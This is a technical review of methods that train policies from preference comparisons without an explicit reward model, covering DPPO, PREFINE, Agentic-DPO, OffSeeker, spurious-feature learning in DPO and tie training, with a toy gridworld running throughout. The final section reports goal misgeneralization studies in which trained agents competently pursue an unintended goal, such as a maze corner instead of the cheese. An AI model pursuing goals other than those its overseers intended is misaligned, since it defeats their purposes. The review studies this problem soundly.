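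Khorasani and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the best policy when judges compare single actions by their soft Q-values. The gridworld judges instead compared whole walks by their rewards. To connect the two cases, the paper's argument replaces the average value of the possible next states with the value of the state the agent actually reached. This ignores the effect of chance on where the agent lands, so the argument holds only when moves have certain outcomes, which they don't in this gridworld.

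DFA probably succeeds for a simpler reason, which is that its training amounts to ordinary trial and error with wins in place of rewards. The best results came with α = 0.001, which gives every pair almost the same weight in training, however strongly the policy already favours one of the walks. Each training step then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely by a similar amount. Because both walks come from the current policy, these steps on average make the policy more likely to beat its current version. This works well here because the rewards are spread evenly around zero, so winning more often usually means a higher reward. If the environment had a rare large reward, this training could favour the wrong action.

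Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, handle chance differently. Their method makes a small random change to the policy and runs the old and new versions side by side. Many judges compare each pair of walks, and inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of votes for one walk into an estimate of the difference in return. Averaged over many pairs, these estimates show whether the change improved the policy, and the method then moves the policy in the direction of improvement. It uses no reward model and does not assume that the policy's probabilities correspond to rewards. Zhang and Ying stress that it uses only local information about which nearby policies are better.

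In principle, this solves the rare-prize problem. The detour returns 19 more than the mud one time in ten and 1 less otherwise. The average difference is 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1, so the method correctly favours the detour. But the method can measure a gap of 19 only if judges sometimes vote for the worse outcome, and a Bradley–Terry judge would do so about once in 180 million votes. In practice, the method therefore has to cap the vote shares. With a cap at 99%, the estimated gap falls from 19 to 4.6, the average becomes −0.44, and the policy moves away from the detour.

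Khorasani and colleagues used this method as a baseline, with a cap of that size, and could not get it to match DFA. They wrote their own version because the original code wasn't available, so the result may reflect their implementation more than the method.

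## Does it work in larger control tasks and language agents?

Simulated robots and language agents have far too many states for a table of action probabilities, so researchers can't compare a trained policy with the best one cell by cell. Most report only how well the policy behaves. As in the gridworlds, a policy could behave well without recovering the reward, by copying good recordings or using abilities it had before preference training.

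### Copying the preferred clips

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained simulated robots on human comparisons in the year that DPO appeared. Their method, DPPO, measures how far a policy is from a recorded clip. In each recorded state, it takes the distance between the motor commands the policy would give and the recorded ones, and then averages over the clip. If d(w) and d(l) are the distances from the preferred and the rejected clip, training maximises

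$$\log\frac{e^{-d(w)}}{e^{-d(w)} + e^{-\lambda d(l)}}$$

which pulls the policy towards the preferred clip and away from the rejected one. The number λ is below 1. If it were 1, only the difference between the distances would matter, and the policy could drift away from both clips at no cost. Because DPPO uses distances instead of log probabilities, the derivation that reads a reward off a policy doesn't apply to it.

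People labelled only 100 to 500 pairs of clips per task. DPPO has no reward model, but it trains a separate network to predict people's choices and uses that network to label many more pairs.

The main test used locomotion tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table separates recordings of a policy's practice from recordings that include an expert. CQL and IQL are standard offline learning algorithms.

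| Method | Practice recordings | Recordings with an expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 55.0 | 102.8 | 78.8 |
| Learned reward, CQL | 43.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |
| Learned reward, IQL | 48.4 | 87.1 | 67.8 |
| True reward, CQL | 69.9 | 100.2 | 85.1 |
| True reward, IQL | 73.2 | 92.3 | 82.7 |

DPPO beat the methods with a learned reward on both kinds of recording. It kept up with methods that used the true reward when there was an expert to copy, but fell behind them otherwise. We would expect this if the comparisons mainly helped it choose which clips to imitate.

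High scores on such datasets are weak evidence of a recovered reward. Li (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms often produce good policies on benchmark datasets even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. These algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour outside the recordings, and in many datasets, behaviour that stays within the recordings is already good.

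On a harder task, turning a pen with a robotic hand, DPPO averaged 75.7, while the two algorithms given the true reward averaged 43.3 and 52.6. Those two already had the reward, so DPPO's lead must come from how the methods train. An and colleagues suspect that learning values is difficult when each action consists of 24 numbers.

They also tried imitating the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns under a learned reward. This averaged only 28.4 with the pen, so DPPO did much more there than copy the best trajectories. But in a set of kitchen tasks, imitation averaged 47.2 and DPPO 51.0, and imitation scored higher on one of the two datasets.

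### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that earns high rewards but ignores safety, and fine-tunes it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. The learner is not given the reward or the cost, but a program, rather than a person, sorts the trajectories using the true cost.

DPO needs two actions to compare in the same state, and two recorded robot trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore draws a second action from the current policy without carrying it out. In a state from a safe trajectory, the recorded action counts as better than the sampled one. In a state from an unsafe trajectory, it counts as worse. Writing a for the recorded action and ã for the sampled one, the loss is

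$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(a,\tilde a)) + \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(\tilde a,a))\big]$$

where Δ(x, y) is the log ratio of x minus the log ratio of y, as in DPO. The term with λ is ordinary imitation of the safe trajectories.

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks. A cost above 1 breaks the safety limit. These are averages of their results:

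| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| Preferences without imitation | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE made the policies much safer and did better than either control on both reward and cost. But the average reward fell by a quarter, and on the BallRun task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41, so Verma and colleagues' claim that PREFINE retains expert-level performance is too generous.

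Removing the imitation term from PREFINE made the reward drop sharply within the first 10,000 training steps, although the cost was even lower than with the term. For example, the HalfCheetah running robot trained without imitation had a cost of zero but a reward of only 0.28, compared with 0.99 for the original policy. The cost penalizes breaking a speed limit, which a robot can avoid by barely moving. The preferences in PREFINE concern only safety, so the policy needs another source of information about the task. The imitation term provides it, because the safe trajectories were also chosen for their high rewards.

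### A recovered cost or copied behaviour?

PREFINE assumes that single actions are better or worse based on whether the whole recording is safe. Suppose the pit is the only danger on the three-route map. A recording of the detour into the pit is unsafe, so PREFINE marks the first step of the detour as worse than a sampled step into the mud, even though the detour is harmless. A safe recording of the detour to the goal produces the opposite preference for that first step, while both recordings lead PREFINE to prefer the goal at the junction. The policy can therefore locate the danger if safe and unsafe trajectories pass through the same places. Verma and colleagues report an overlap of roughly 70% between their safe and unsafe sets.

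The paper also reports the share of sampled comparisons with a wrong label, which fell during training from about 70% to 62% for HalfCheetah and from about 54% to 38% for a two-legged walker. It isn't clear what these figures measure. The paper treats them as label noise, but it also defines a mismatch as a pair with one safe trajectory and one unsafe one, which is what a useful pair should contain.

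If most labels were wrong, the policy could still improve, because the loss begins as a form of imitation. Chen and Yuille (2026) prove this for a similar loss in *Agentic-DPO*. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and when the samples come from the policy itself, the gradient that lowers their probability averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves the imitation gradient multiplied by β/2. For the unsafe trajectories, the same argument gives an imitation gradient with the opposite sign, which makes them less likely.

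PREFINE starts by copying the actions in safe trajectories and avoiding those in unsafe ones, whether or not the sampled actions were really better or worse. Later the weights change, and the policy's log ratios might come to reflect the cost of each action. Verma and colleagues did not compare these ratios with the true costs.

Their imitation control doesn't settle the question either, because it was trained only on the 100 safe trajectories, while PREFINE also used the original policy and 20 unsafe trajectories. Fine-tuning the original policy by imitation alone would have shown how much the unsafe trajectories added.

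### Learning the world before the task

The reward-free method of Yang and colleagues learns how the environment works from recordings without labels, and only then uses comparisons to find out what to do in it. It relies on the fact that a value is a sum of future visits multiplied by rewards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

Here M is the expected (and, if necessary, discounted) number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. On the map, a walker who takes the detour and tosses a coin at the junction visits the junction once and, on average, the goal and the pit half a time each. The detour is worth 1 × 0 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Changing the task changes only r, because the visits depend on the map and the policy. If the goal's reward rises to 10, the same visits give the detour a value of 5.

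A robot has too many states to list, so a network represents each state s compactly as a list of numbers, B(s), and each task as another list, z. The reward of a state is then approximately z · B(s). During pretraining, the network is trained on randomly chosen values of z and learns a policy for each. All of the training data comes from fixed recordings.

The comparisons then only have to determine z. Averaging B(s) over the states in a clip gives a summary b, and the loss is

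$$L(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(z\cdot b_w - z\cdot b_l\big)\right]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with z · b in place of the return. Only a few hundred numbers have to be learned, and every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. The product z · B(s) gives a reward for every state, so z is a compact form of a reward model, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as not needing one.

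Their analysis also keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart. The resulting policy's value falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}|r - \hat r| + \varepsilon$$

where the first term comes from errors in the reward inferred from the comparisons, r̂, and ε from errors in the pretrained network. More comparisons can reduce only the first.

### The same recordings, different tasks

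For each robot, Yang and colleagues used 5 million recorded steps from an agent that had explored without a reward. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for each task by comparing their true returns. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each domain. The second column shows the best average among five earlier offline methods. The third column shows searching for z with the pretrained network fixed, and the last shows the full method, which also fine-tunes the network.

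| Domain | Best earlier method | Search for z only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

DPPO, one of the earlier methods, averaged only 242 on the walker and 16 on PointMass, where a dot has to reach a goal in a maze. This fits the pattern in DPPO's D4RL results, since an exploring agent provides few good clips to copy.

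The full method learned to make the same walker stand, walk, run or do flips from the same recordings, depending on which comparisons it was given. The comparisons must have determined which task it learned, since caution about leaving the recordings would favour the same behaviour every time. With 200 comparisons instead of 2,000, performance on the quadruped tasks fell by only about 10%.

The PointMass maze has four rooms, and the dot starts in the top-left one. The full method scored 927 for a goal in that room, 598 and 753 for goals in the neighbouring rooms, and 6 for a goal in the bottom-right room. The exploring agent had rarely visited the bottom-right room, and the short clips gave little information about it. This is the coverage problem again, and it affected both what the network learned about the maze and the comparisons.

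Yang and colleagues also compared their method with others that received true rewards for 10,000 recorded steps. For this test, they built all 2,000 pairs from the same number of steps. Their method had the highest average on Cheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker or PointMass. Only their method fine-tuned its network for the task, so these results don't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

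A better control used an ordinary reward model, fitted to the comparisons, to fine-tune the same kind of network. The control's returns were 14–24% lower in the three robot domains, so the comparisons contained information that the fitted reward did not capture.

The method could in principle pass the most demanding test of recovery, which is acting well on a changed map. After a rockfall, the visits would be wrong but z could stay the same, so the learner would only need to relearn the map. Yang and colleagues did not test this or measure how closely z · B(s) follows the true reward, though they show one plot in which clips with similar returns lie close together after fine-tuning.

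### Agents that search the web

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to imitate 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. The agent then attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave them about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

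The agent used the live web to produce these pairs but not during DPO training, which saves money. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for only 50 steps of online training with GRPO, which reinforces an agent's better attempts. They report zero search fees for offline training, but this leaves out the searches needed to produce the recordings.

DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, where accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. But the agent had most of its ability before it was trained on comparisons. On a test of Chinese web search, it scored 19.7% after imitating 2,000 trajectories, 24.2% after imitating all 33,000, and 26.6% after DPO.

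Zhou and colleagues argue that strong research agents don't need online reinforcement learning. Their agent beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size trained online, on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. But in their table, WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained 7 to 16 points from online training after imitation, while DeepDive-9B gained at most 3 points and got slightly worse on one benchmark. The models and data differ, so we can't tell from these results which kind of training is better.

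It is also hard to tell what the agent learned from the comparisons. Some of the best-scored attempts may have succeeded because a search happened to return a useful page, and DPO can't separate that luck from good decisions. Zhou and colleagues don't report a control in which the agent continued training by imitating only the best-scored attempts.

### Learning from likely mistakes

At each step of an expert's trajectory, Agentic-DPO samples four possible actions from the agent in training and discards any that are unreadable or equivalent to the expert's. It treats the most likely remaining action as the rejected one, without carrying it out. The loss combines DPO with imitation of the expert, much as in PREFINE.

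Chen and Yuille also rewrite each trajectory in several formats, for example by renaming the tools, so that the agent learns the decision rather than its wording. The fairest control is imitation with the same rewriting. These are the success rates, in per cent, for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Imitation with rewriting | Agentic-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench (using tools) | 78.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
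| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 21.7 | 23.8 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 45.6 | 52.4 | 64.4 | – |

On StableToolBench, rewriting accounted for most of the improvement. On τ-bench and Mind2Web, the rejected actions made a large difference even with the same expert data. On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO did about as well as GRPO, which received rewards and acted in the environment throughout training. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO.

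However, nobody judged the actions. Chen and Yuille assume that the expert's choice is better than any different one, so the labels say what the expert did and not what the reward was. In a simplified version of the method, the rejected action is a random draw from the reference policy. If q(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a, the best policy under the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{q(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

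With β = 1, this is the expert's own policy, and the implicit reward of an action is log(q/π_ref). Suppose an expert on the map takes the mud 90% of the time out of habit. The implicit reward is then 0.59 for the mud and −1.61 for the detour, whatever the true rewards are. We can recover the advantages from the expert's choices only if the expert follows the best policy for the reward.

Unlike this version, the real method picks likely mistakes, updates them during training and uses a very small β. It can therefore learn more than imitation does from the same demonstrations, but it still relies on the expert's behavior to define what is good. It also learns only in states that the expert visited, which Chen and Yuille acknowledge as its main limitation compared with online training.

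### Does preference training only refine existing abilities?

A student project at Stanford supports scepticism about training language agents on preferences alone. The students trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play text-based cooking games. In each pair, the preferred command came from the fastest solution and the rejected one was a random alternative. On 500 new games, the untrained model won none, DPO alone won 6%, and imitation won 37%. DPO after imitation won 36%, but shortened the average game from 10.0 steps to 8.9.

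During DPO training, the rejected commands became less likely, but the preferred ones hardly became more likely. A model that gives the right command little probability improves little by learning to avoid a random wrong one. The reduction in steps is less certain, because the average step count includes lost games, some of which end early. The reported results also have no error bars.

Agentic-DPO depends on earlier training too. Without an initial stage of imitation, it scored 0% on StableToolBench because none of the agent's outputs followed the required format. This shows that DPO couldn't teach the format, but it is little evidence of whether DPO can teach the agent which action to choose. On τ-bench, where imitation had already taught the format, adding rejected actions raised success from 23.8% to 41.4%, a larger gain than the word "refinement" suggests.

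The sceptical view is partly right about Yang and colleagues' robots, since they learned to move in pretraining, before any training on comparisons. But the pretrained network had a policy for every z, and nothing in pretraining favoured running over standing. The comparisons determined which behaviour to aim for, as a reward would. The language agents had already learned both the skills and the task by imitation, so better results after DPO can't provide the same evidence that comparisons taught them what to aim for.

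## Does the policy learn the reward or something that goes along with it?

Suppose the goal is in the top-right corner of the map in every recorded walk, so every route that reaches the goal also reaches the corner. Each route then has the same return whether the reward is 2 for the goal and 0 for the corner, 0 for the goal and 2 for the corner, or 1 for each. Judges make the same choices in all three cases, however many pairs they compare. The rewards lead to different behavior only on a new map with the goal somewhere else, where a walker following the first reward goes to the goal and one following the second goes to an empty corner.

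The corner is a *spurious feature*: it goes along with reward in the training data but doesn't cause it. This ambiguity is about what the reward is for, whereas reward shaping concerns when the reward arrives.

A learner that uses a table with one entry per cell goes to the corner on the new map, because the table doesn't represent the goal. Another model might score a route by adding a weight for the goal and a weight for the corner. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and each ends at 1. If the model's input represents the corner twice as strongly as the goal, the corner ends up contributing 1.6 to the score and the goal 0.4. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, so how much each feature contributes depends on how the model represents its input.

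### When the two sometimes come apart

Most correlations are imperfect. Suppose each pair compares a route paved with red tiles to one paved with grey, and only one of the two reaches the goal. In 90% of pairs, that is the red route. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, so judges choose the route that reaches it 73% of the time, whatever its colour. Red routes therefore win 68% of their comparisons, even though no judge cares about colour.

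In the remaining 10% of pairs, the judges choose the grey route 73% of the time, which shows what they want. A learner that fits all the choice probabilities exactly must give red a weight of zero.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO generally doesn't get that far. In their model, each behaviour y has a list of features φ(y), and the policy has a list of weights θ:

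$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$$

The gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected behaviours is βθ̃·Δφ, where θ̃ is the change in the weights since the start of training and Δφ is the features of the preferred behaviour minus those of the rejected one. DPO therefore amounts to logistic regression on Δφ.

Their first theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Training changes only the weights, and the features themselves stay fixed.
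- Each feature is either causal or spurious, and changing only the spurious ones would leave people's preferences as they were.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others. This rules out the goal that always lies in the corner.
- Training changes the weights only a little, so the gap βθ̃·Δφ stays well below 1 for nearly all pairs.

The last assumption lets them replace the DPO loss with a quadratic approximation, which has an explicit solution. With one causal and one spurious feature, the spurious weight changes by

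$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a\,m_s - b\,m_c}{ad - b^2}$$

Here m_c is the average difference in the causal feature between the two behaviours, preferred minus rejected, and m_s is the same average for the spurious feature. The average squared difference is a for the causal feature and d for the spurious one, and b is the average product of the two differences.

Training can put weight on the spurious feature in two ways. The first is *mean bias*. If winners have more of the feature on average, m_s is positive and the first training step raises the spurious weight. The second is *correlation leakage*. If b isn't zero, some of the causal feature's influence ends up on the spurious one, even when m_s is zero. By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either m_s or b is nonzero. These quantities are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs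 from the same source doesn't change them.

A second theorem shows that the policy's shortfall from the best possible performance on new data is at most the sum of an estimation error, which shrinks with more training pairs, and a shift error, which doesn't. This theorem also requires that the sizes of the features and weights be limited and that the loss not curve much more sharply on the new data than on the old. The spurious weight does no harm while the old correlations last. If only the average spurious difference changes, the expected log-likelihood changes by roughly β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in that average.

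### Do correct labels prevent it?

The word "generically" excludes cases where the two channels cancel exactly, which can happen with correct labels. With the red tiles, a and d are 1, b is 0.8, m_c is 0.46 and m_s is 0.37. Both a·m_s and b·m_c are then 0.37, so the spurious weight is zero.

There is a general reason for the cancellation. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model on the causal features alone, and the policy can represent those features, the exact DPO loss is minimized when the spurious features get zero weight, however strong the correlations are. Moya and colleagues don't assume Bradley–Terry judges, and their theorem treats the averages and the correlations as if they could vary independently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons always leave some weight on spurious features.

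Training can still go wrong before it reaches the minimum. At the first step, each feature's weight grows in proportion to its average difference, so red gains 80% as much weight as the goal. Two such features would together outweigh the goal on a map where both pointed the wrong way. Later training removes the weight on red, but slowly. In the quadratic approximation, the model learns what red and the goal have in common nine times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the factor is 199. Stopping when the loss has almost levelled off could therefore leave most of the spurious weight in place.

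One of the paper's simulations is consistent with this. Its judges followed the Bradley–Terry model on the causal features alone. The policy's weight on the spurious features overshot the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high when training ended after 15,000 steps. In another simulation, the judges responded to the spurious features, so a policy that gave those features weight accurately reflected its judges' preferences.

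### Twenty-five per cent, with any amount of data

Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network whose input was a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. The network was a reward model, not a policy, but it had the same kind of loss. They trained it on data in which the spurious features were correlated with quality, and tested it on data with that correlation reversed. It picked the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed about the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

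The settings suggest a simpler reason for this result than the theorems it appears to confirm. The labels depended on a hidden quality. Each of the ten causal features measured this quality with noise as large as the variation in the quality, while one spurious feature appears to have tracked it almost exactly. The best possible prediction from these inputs relies on the spurious feature, so no amount of data from the same source would train a model not to use it. Real data could easily have this structure. For example, an answer's length is easier to measure exactly than its helpfulness.

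In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect that value but tracked it in training with a correlation strength of 0.99. A program always labelled the hotel with the higher true value as preferred, and the model trained on 5,000 pairs, seeing each once.

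After DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. The causal attributes must have had some influence, or the last figure would have been below 50%. With a correlation this strong and training this short, the test resembles the case where the goal is always in the corner. The reported figures don't include the model before DPO, which may already have associated new buildings and premium chains with good hotels.

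### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good behaviours that differ in their spurious features. It labels these pairs at random, so each behaviour is preferred half the time. On the map, such a pair could be a red and a grey route that both reach the goal. The DPO loss stays the same.

We can see why this works from the loss on a single tie. Let m be the gap in implicit reward between the two routes. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

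$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

When labels are evenly split between the two routes, the average loss has its minimum, 0.693, at m = 0, where m is the policy's preference gap in favour of the red route. Suppose m = 2. A label for the red route pushes the gap up with weight 0.12, and a label for the grey route pushes it down with weight 0.88. The downward push is stronger until the gap reaches zero. Because the two routes are equal in every causal feature, the policy can close the gap only by changing its weights on spurious features.

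Tied pairs reduce a preference for red only until it reaches zero. Pairs in which the better route is always grey would also reduce it, but too many of them could make the policy avoid red.

Moya and colleagues prove that ties shrink the spurious weights, under the earlier assumptions and a further one that rules out ties that strengthen the spurious signal by way of the other features. In the simplest case, if a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the remaining share of the spurious weight is at most

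$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. If 30% of pairs are ties and their spurious features vary five times as much, at most 32% of the weight remains.

In the network experiment, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%, though ties made little difference when the training set was small. In the hotel test, the ties were pairs of nearly equal value and made up 30% of the data:

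| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties of low spurious contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties of high spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference in the last column must come from the contrast. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11 points, and making 50% of them ties raised it by only 22.

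When the goal is in the corner, ties can even help the model learn which of the two earns the reward. An empty corner and another empty cell are both worth nothing, so a tie between them trains the model to give the corner no weight, which leaves the goal with the full 2. But this requires walks recorded on a map where the corner is empty.

Training on ties also requires someone to know that the two behaviours are equally good. Moya and colleagues show that near-ties work as long as the difference in causal features is small compared with the difference in spurious ones. A biased judge is a bigger problem. If judges are swayed by length, some of the pairs they call equal will pair a long, weak answer with a short, better one. Training the policy to be indifferent between those two teaches it the judges' mistaken view that length makes up for quality.

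### Which ties, and which labels?

Training on a tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between the two behaviours in it. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose ties by how much they can correct the policy. They first train a model on ordinary pairs, then measure the difference in implicit reward between the two behaviours in every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest differences in either direction. Selecting ties this way requires only running the model, not a list of the spurious features.

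With 500 ties in a version of the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% with chosen ties and 74.6% with random ones. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always preferred, and the researchers inserted emojis that usually went along with safety in training and against it in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. A tie with a large gap doesn't necessarily help. The theory shows that some ties increase the policy's reliance on spurious features, because the policy readjusts its other weights in response. The method also starts from an existing pool of ties, so it doesn't help find them.

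In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found ties in data that wasn't designed to include them. They wanted a language model to answer questions more accurately about documents it had already studied. In each pair, the preferred answer was the reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was also factually correct, so the two answers differed only in style, and DPO was training the model to abandon correct answers because of their wording.

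One method reverses the labels on pairs that agree on the facts and differ only in style, instead of labelling them at random, and adjusts their weight. Suppose two pairs in five involve a real factual error and three differ only in style. Giving each reversed pair a weight of ⅔ makes the style signals cancel, since 2 − 3 × ⅔ = 0. At the start of training, the ordinary pairs already push the model towards their style, and randomly labelled pairs don't counteract this because they exert no push on average. The method improved accuracy on a reading-comprehension test, while standard DPO did not. However, the proof of cancellation covers only the first training step and assumes that every pair has the same difference in style. The method also needs a language model to identify the pairs that agree on the facts.

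### Data that carry their own giveaway

Some ways of collecting comparisons practically guarantee spurious features. One cheap recipe has a large and a small language model answer every prompt and marks the large model's answer as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any difference in the two models' habits then predicts the label. If the preferred model uses some stylistic feature in a share p of its answers and the other model in a share q, someone who looks only at that feature guesses the label correctly with probability

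$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p - q|$$

For example, if the large model uses bullet points in 70% of answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Adding more prompts doesn't change this. Differences in style may also vary by subject, so two models that look alike on average can still be told apart on mathematics questions.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts but with answers from different sources. Answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Answers from a single pair of models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several such pairs. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models they tested. The single-pair data had neither the judge nor the variety of models, so comparing the first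 two results alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from spurious features.

Training data for agents can have the same weakness. In Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO, any habit unique to the expert predicts the preference label. Rewriting the trajectories removes some of these cues, which may be one reason it helped.

### Is a separate reward model safer?

The linear theory gives no reason to expect that fitting a separate reward model would avoid learning spurious features. Moya and colleagues point out that fitting a linear reward model to comparisons is the same problem as DPO with β = 1 and a reference of zero, so spurious features enter through the same two channels. In a small simulation, the fitted reward model also kept its weight on the spurious feature as the data grew.

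Language models generalize between answers differently from linear models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with separately trained reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit rewards were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

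Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum of log ratios for the particular tokens in the answer, so it depends more on the wording. In their experiments, implicit rewards often did worse than separate reward models when the test answers expressed familiar content in different words. They did about as well or better when the subject changed, so they don't always do worse out of distribution.

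The same paper argues against one popular explanation, that an implicit reward scores answers badly because the policy must first learn to produce good ones. It proves that a model can learn to recognise correct answers through its implicit reward without being able to generate them. The proof doesn't refute the explanation Swamy and colleagues prefer, which concerns how many examples each kind of model needs.

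A new route to the same goal is the walker's equivalent of an unfamiliar wording. A reward model with a weight for the goal scores that route correctly, whereas a tabular policy's log ratios give no information about cells that the training routes never entered. But if the goal was always in the corner during training, the reward model may also have put its weight on the corner.

### Acting in the environment doesn't separate them either

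A walker who acts throughout training and receives the true reward has the same problem if every training map has the goal in the corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first circulated in 2021). They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent in mazes where cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often ignored it and went to the corner. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

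*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies which goal an agent learns when more than one fits the training reward. The agents saw images of small mazes and earned a reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross. Colour and shape always went together in training, so the reward could have been for either. After training, the researchers placed two objects in each maze, ran 100 episodes for every possible pair of objects, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

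Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the agents' choices from those scores. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents behaved as though they were pursuing a consistent reward, but the training reward had specified only part of it.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. This resembles the result for the corner that the model's input represented twice as strongly. When the data don't settle which feature determines the reward, the model relies mostly on the more salient one.

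Ninety-six of the agents were then trained on a second goal, which could be the same object or a different one. They kept their preference for features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. The order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences. These were small image-based networks in toy mazes, but language agents also go through several stages of training.

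Interaction would help if the goal and the corner were in different places on some of the training maps, but so would recorded comparisons from those maps. Interaction has an advantage only when the agent can reach informative situations that the recordings lack.

The lasting influence of earlier training also matters when reading a reward from a DPO policy. If the reference policy already heads for corners and the comparisons don't discourage this, the log ratios will show no preference for corners even though the walker still goes there.
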